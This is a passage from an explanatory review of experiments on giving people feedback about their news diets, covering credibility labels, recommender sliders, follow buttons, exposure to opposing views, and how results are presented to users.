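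The score shown to users also differed from the one that Gillani and colleagues analysed. The displayed score covered only connections within a sample of 32,000 accounts and gave prominent accounts more weight, whereas the analysis covered everyone the user followed and weighted them equally. Suppose someone follows ten left-leaning and ten right-leaning accounts, all in the sample, and each left-leaning account has three times the weight of each right-leaning one. The displayed score would be based on a split of 75% to 25%, with an entropy of 0.81 in base 2, while the analysis would use an even split, with an entropy of 1. A user could therefore improve the displayed score without improving the one used to judge whether the experiment had worked.

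In *How Does Empowering Users with Greater System Control Affect News Filter Bubbles?* (Liu, Shivaram and colleagues, 2024), 102 Americans used a political news recommender in late 2021 until they had voted 30 articles up or down. Half of them also had a page that showed the political lean and mix of topics in their recommendations, with sliders to change both. The system sent them to this page after every five articles.

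The page made people more aware of how little variety they were getting. On a scale from 0 (neutral) to 2 (most partisan), the recommendations became 0.20 points less partisan with the sliders and 0.08 points less partisan without them, though that difference could be due to chance. People who started with fairly partisan recommendations moved towards the centre, but those who started with moderate ones moved slightly towards the extremes.

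The sliders didn't make the recommendations more diverse overall. On a scale from 0 to 1, diversity fell by 0.17 in the group with sliders and by 0.16 in the group without them. A diet can become less extreme and less diverse at the same time. If someone replaces an equal mix of far-left and far-right articles with only centrist ones, their extremeness falls from 2 to 0, but the number of positions they read falls from two to one. An assessment that reported both scores would show this person that the same change improved one and worsened the other.

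### Information with and without a chance to act

The largest recent trial suggests why feedback so often has little effect. In *Frictions in News Consumption*, Braghieri, Levy and Trachtman (2026) ran a five-week experiment with more than 3,000 American Facebook users in early 2025. They assessed each person's "news portfolio", the news pages that person followed, for slant, using scores based on who shares each outlet, and for reliability, using NewsGuard ratings.

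Participants first described the portfolio they would like. On average, their actual portfolios were more partisan and less reliable than the ones they wanted. The gap in slant was roughly the distance between MSNBC and the *New York Times*, and the gap in reliability was 15 points out of 100. Comparing people's portfolios with their own goals fits the later definition of informational health, the state a person aspires to, much better than comparing them with a common target. People may have exaggerated how much they care about reliability, but many later chose pages that brought their portfolios closer to what they had described.

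People judged the slant of their own portfolios fairly well, with a correlation of 0.61 between perceived and actual slant. They were much worse at judging reliability, where the correlation was only 0.19. They also seem to have built their portfolios without much thought, since 70% couldn't remember the last news page they had followed.

Braghieri and colleagues then randomly divided the participants into groups. One group saw reliability ratings for the pages they followed and for their portfolio as a whole, which is very close to the credibility part of an informational health assessment. Another group got no ratings but saw a menu of news pages with buttons to follow or unfollow each one. Two more groups got the buttons together with ratings of either reliability or slant. The results, compared with a control group that got nothing, were:

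| What people got | Slant of portfolio | Reliability of portfolio |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability ratings only | No detectable change | No significant change |
| Buttons only | Less slanted | No significant change |
| Buttons and slant ratings | Less slanted | No significant change |
| Buttons and reliability ratings | Less slanted | Higher by 0.21 standard deviations |

By the end of the experiment, people had added an average of 0.09 news pages if they got only reliability ratings, 1.90 if they got only buttons, and 2.00 if they got both. Slant ratings made little difference, presumably because people already knew roughly how the outlets were slanted. People learned something new from the reliability ratings, but they acted on it only when they also had buttons.

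The three groups with buttons reduced the average slant of their portfolios by about 0.24 standard deviations, mainly by adding outlets from the other side rather than switching to centrist ones. The changes were still there four weeks later. Among people who let the researchers track their browsing, following a page through the menu more than doubled the chance of visiting that outlet's site in the next month.

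The menu offered each person 12 new pages from across the political spectrum and left out unreliable outlets. In the following four weeks, only 6.3% of the people who got buttons without ratings added a news page from outside the menu. Simulated random choices produced different portfolios, so people weren't choosing from the menu at random. But whoever compiles such a menu still has a lot of influence over the resulting diets.

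An assessment could therefore inform people accurately and still leave their information diets unchanged. Braghieri and colleagues gave the ratings only once, so regular reports might do better. But a results page would probably achieve more if people could follow another outlet or turn down personalisation directly from the page.

### Credibility labels beside the news

Another option is to show ratings while people are choosing what to read. Aslett, Guess and colleagues (2022), in *News credibility labels have limited average effects on news diet quality*, tested this with NewsGuard's browser extension, which at the time put green and red marks beside links in search results and social media feeds. In May and June 2020, they surveyed a broadly representative sample of Americans and offered a randomly chosen group of them an incentive to install the extension. Both surveys were completed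 by 3,337 people, of whom 968 also shared their browsing records.

The labels were available for three to four weeks, until NewsGuard began charging for them on 1 July. Aslett and colleagues report that 80% of the treatment group passed checks for a working extension at both the start and end of this period, but elsewhere they say that only 57% of those who completed the second survey installed it.

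On average, the labels had no detectable effect on what people read. All the estimated effects were smaller than 0.08 standard deviations, whether measured by the average NewsGuard score of each person's news or by the number and share of visits to reliable and unreliable sites. The labels also didn't change people's trust in the media, or their belief in ten true and false statements about Covid and the Black Lives Matter movement. Of those who installed the extension, 94% felt neutral or positive about it.

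Most people had little room to improve. Before the trial, their news already scored an average of 87.6 out of 100, and more than 65% of them had visited no unreliable sites in the previous two to three weeks. Many also probably saw few labels, because the median person spent only a few seconds a day on Google's results pages.

Among the tenth of people with the least reliable diets (about 97 of the 968), however, the average score rose by 5.4% while the labels were available and by 8.6% in the two weeks afterwards, relative to the average before the trial. Regression to the mean can't easily explain this, because it would have affected the control group too. The larger rise after the labels disappeared could mean that people had learned which sites to avoid. But the researchers hadn't planned this analysis in advance, and they call the evidence suggestive. To settle the question, another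 trial would need to recruit many more people with poor diets.

### Good intentions

Some studies look more encouraging because they measure what people say they will do. HearHere, the website by Jeon and colleagues, let people adjust the mix of conservative and liberal articles on a topic and see their own opinion mapped alongside other people's comments. After the 94 participants had used it for about 15 minutes a day for three days, their average score on five questions about escaping echo chambers rose significantly.

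The wording of the questions could explain the rise. Before using the site, people answered questions about their habits, such as "How often do you read something you disagree with?" Afterwards, they answered questions about their plans, such as "How often will you read something you disagree with?" Scores could therefore rise because people intended to change their reading, even if they never did. The study also had no control group, and it excluded people who didn't use the site every day.

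Participants divided their reading on HearHere almost equally, with 48% from their preferred side and 52% from the other. But the site offered equal numbers of conservative and liberal articles, so clicking at random would have produced a similar split. Nobody tracked what participants read elsewhere or after the three days.

*Algorithmic Mirror* (2025) also leaves open whether people change their habits after seeing their results. The tool displays up to ten years of a person's YouTube viewing, using the history file that Google lets them download. Participants reflected on what they had watched, partly because a researcher was there to prompt them. Some said they might change their habits, but the study couldn't follow them long enough to find out.

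In *I Started to Actually Develop Confidence*, Khatiwada, Syed and colleagues (2026) observed 100 people, mostly aged 18 to 34, reading news articles in a laboratory. They gave half of them a dashboard with information about bias, source quality and credibility. People with the dashboard did more web searches to check what they read, identified false information better and felt more confident in their judgements. The researchers describe these as indicative patterns, not definitive causal effects. It is also uncertain whether people would keep checking articles at home when they are not being observed.

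### Whether a more varied diet does any good

Even if feedback changes what people read, they may not benefit. The best evidence on political balance comes from experiments that directly changed people's exposure.

Levy (2020), in *Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization*, recruited 37,494 American Facebook users in early 2018. Levy offered one group subscriptions to up to four liberal outlets, offered another group up to four conservative outlets, and made no offer to a control group. About half the people in each treatment group accepted at least one outlet. Facebook's algorithm then determined which posts appeared in their feeds, and they chose which ones to open.

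The offers also changed what people read outside Facebook. The difference in slant between the news sites the two treatment groups visited was 14% of the normal difference between liberals and conservatives.

About two months later, 17,635 people answered questions about politics. Levy measured how much more warmly they felt towards their own party than towards the other, on a scale from 0 to 100. This gap was 0.58 points smaller among people offered outlets from the other side than among people offered outlets from their own. Among those who subscribed, the effect was 0.96 points. By comparison, the gap in the US population grew by 3.8 to 10.5 points from 1996 to 2016, depending on the survey sample. Levy found no evidence that the slant of the outlets changed people's opinions on political issues.

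This is modestly encouraging for anyone who hopes that an assessment will reduce hostility between parties. The lack of an effect on opinions may also reassure Toriumi and Yamamoto, who worry that a digital diet could become a form of brainwashing. But people who follow an assessor's advice may get less variety than they expect. Facebook showed Levy's participants fewer posts from new outlets on the other side than from new ones on their own side.

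In a 2020 Facebook experiment, Nyhan and colleagues cut the content that more than 23,000 users saw from like-minded sources by about a third for three months. They found no measurable effect on any of eight political attitudes, including hostility towards the other party. This doesn't necessarily contradict Levy's results, because the effects Levy found were small enough for many studies to miss. Showing people fewer like-minded posts also differs from adding a newspaper they have agreed to follow, as Levy did.

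Exposure to opposing political views can also backfire. In an experiment published in 2018, Christopher Bail and colleagues paid American Twitter users to spend a month following an automated account that reposted messages from politicians, commentators and organisations on the other side. Republicans became substantially more conservative. Democrats became slightly more liberal, but the change was small enough to be due to chance.

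Later research suggests that backfire is uncommon. Levy's participants became slightly less hostile. In 2019, Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter published tests of factual corrections on 52 issues and found no case in which a correction strengthened the false belief. Corrections are different from a month of partisan messages, so these tests don't refute Bail's result, but they suggest an assessor should worry more about having no effect than about making people more extreme. The choice of material may also matter, and a news report from the other side is probably a safer recommendation than a politician's attacks.

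The case for improving credibility may be stronger than the case for improving balance. Braghieri and colleagues cite several experiments in which the accounts people followed on social media affected their knowledge and beliefs. Someone who replaces an unreliable health site with a reliable one could benefit even if their politics never change. The NewsGuard trial found no such benefit on average, but it didn't change the average diet, so it couldn't test what happens when a diet improves.

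### Choices in presenting the results

An assessor also has to decide when to give people their results. Munson and colleagues distinguish feedback given before someone opens an article, while they read it, and afterwards. A label in a list of headlines can influence the next click. A monthly report comes too late for that, but it can reveal a pattern that no single article shows. The report could identify an imbalance, and labels could then help the person correct it.

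Frequent prompts have a drawback. *Compass* (2026), a study of tools for adjusting social media feeds, reviews evidence that people reflect best on an activity while they are doing it, but that intrusive prompts cause frustration and resistance. It also notes that automatic tracking removes a benefit of keeping records by hand. Someone who has to write down every article may hesitate before opening the next one, but a background log doesn't interrupt them. Diaries may therefore be better than logs for changing a person's information diet, even though they measure it much less accurately.

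Showing people how they compare with others can improve their habits or worsen them. Munson and colleagues cite research in which households that used less energy than their neighbours could start using more after learning this. The same could happen with news. Someone who gets 40% of their news from their largest source might stop worrying about it on learning that the average is 60%. In the energy research, adding a happy face for good results and a sad face for poor ones prevented the increase in energy use. But showing a happy face also tells people what they ought to do, which is hard to reconcile with letting each person define their own informational health.

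*Breaking Political Filter Bubbles via Social Comparison* (2024) is more optimistic about comparisons. It describes Balancer as a form of self-comparison that helped a few users but not most, and bases its own approach on comparing people with others. *Me Among Us* (2026) applied several kinds of comparison to data donation. Before deciding whether to donate, some people saw their records beside their own earlier patterns, some saw them beside other donors' averages, and some saw how their records would fit into the collective data. This kind of feedback could help an assessor collect records, but a decision to donate doesn't show whether a person's diet will change.

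A person could also compare their results with a goal of their own. According to research that Munson and colleagues review, goals work best when they are specific, challenging and achievable, and when people can track their progress. "Read two articles a week from a newspaper I usually avoid" meets these conditions better than "raise my diversity score", because the person knows what to do next.

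Munson and colleagues also suggest sharing results with others. Two people with opposing politics could agree to read each other's recommendations, which gives them a friendly reason to read something new. A news site could also display the balance of a person's reading beside their comments, but this would reveal private information and give people a reason to open articles just for show.

### Who objects and who volunteers

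Some people resent the suggestion that their information diet needs attention. Gillani and colleagues sent 1,273 Twitter users an invitation that described echo chambers and said that engaging with different views was important for democracy. One recipient replied that "any kind of discussion with the left is a total waste of time". Another said they had already seen enough right-wing "garbage". A third denied being in an echo chamber and said there was nobody on Twitter they agreed with about most things.

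Not all the objections were defensive. Some recipients said their politics didn't fit on a line from left to right, and others blamed algorithms or institutions for a problem the researchers seemed to treat as individuals' responsibility. An assessor could avoid some of this resistance by inviting people without lecturing them and asking what they want to know about their own reading.

Some people who had agreed to take part resisted too. In the HearHere study, scores rose in most groups, but among people with both a strong interest in politics and a clear political position, the average fell by a small, statistically insignificant amount. In interviews, people with a strong interest in politics said they wanted more control over the site so they could find more articles they agreed with, while those with less interest wanted it so they could see a wider range. Letting everyone choose their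 own settings could therefore widen some people's information diets and narrow others'.

The volunteers are also unusual. Only 7% of those invited to use Social Mirror did so, and among the 39 who stated their politics, 26 were liberal and seven were conservative. Balancer's users were mostly liberal men, partly because many of the outlets that publicised it had left-leaning audiences. A control group allows a fair comparison among volunteers, but it can't show how everyone else would respond. Volunteers might respond more strongly because they care about balance, or less strongly because they already read widely.

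Braghieri and colleagues reduced this problem by paying participants and recruiting them through advertisements that didn't reveal the study's subject. A public assessment could offer payment too, but it couldn't hide its purpose.

Even an assessment with a strong effect could do little good if few people with poor information diets take it. Suppose a news app offers an assessment to 10,000 users, of whom 1,000 have very one-sided diets. If 10% of the other 9,000 users accept but only 2% of the one-sided group do, the app will assess 920 people, of whom 20 have very one-sided diets. Even if seeing their results led half of those 20 to read more widely, the assessment would have helped only 10 of the 1,000.
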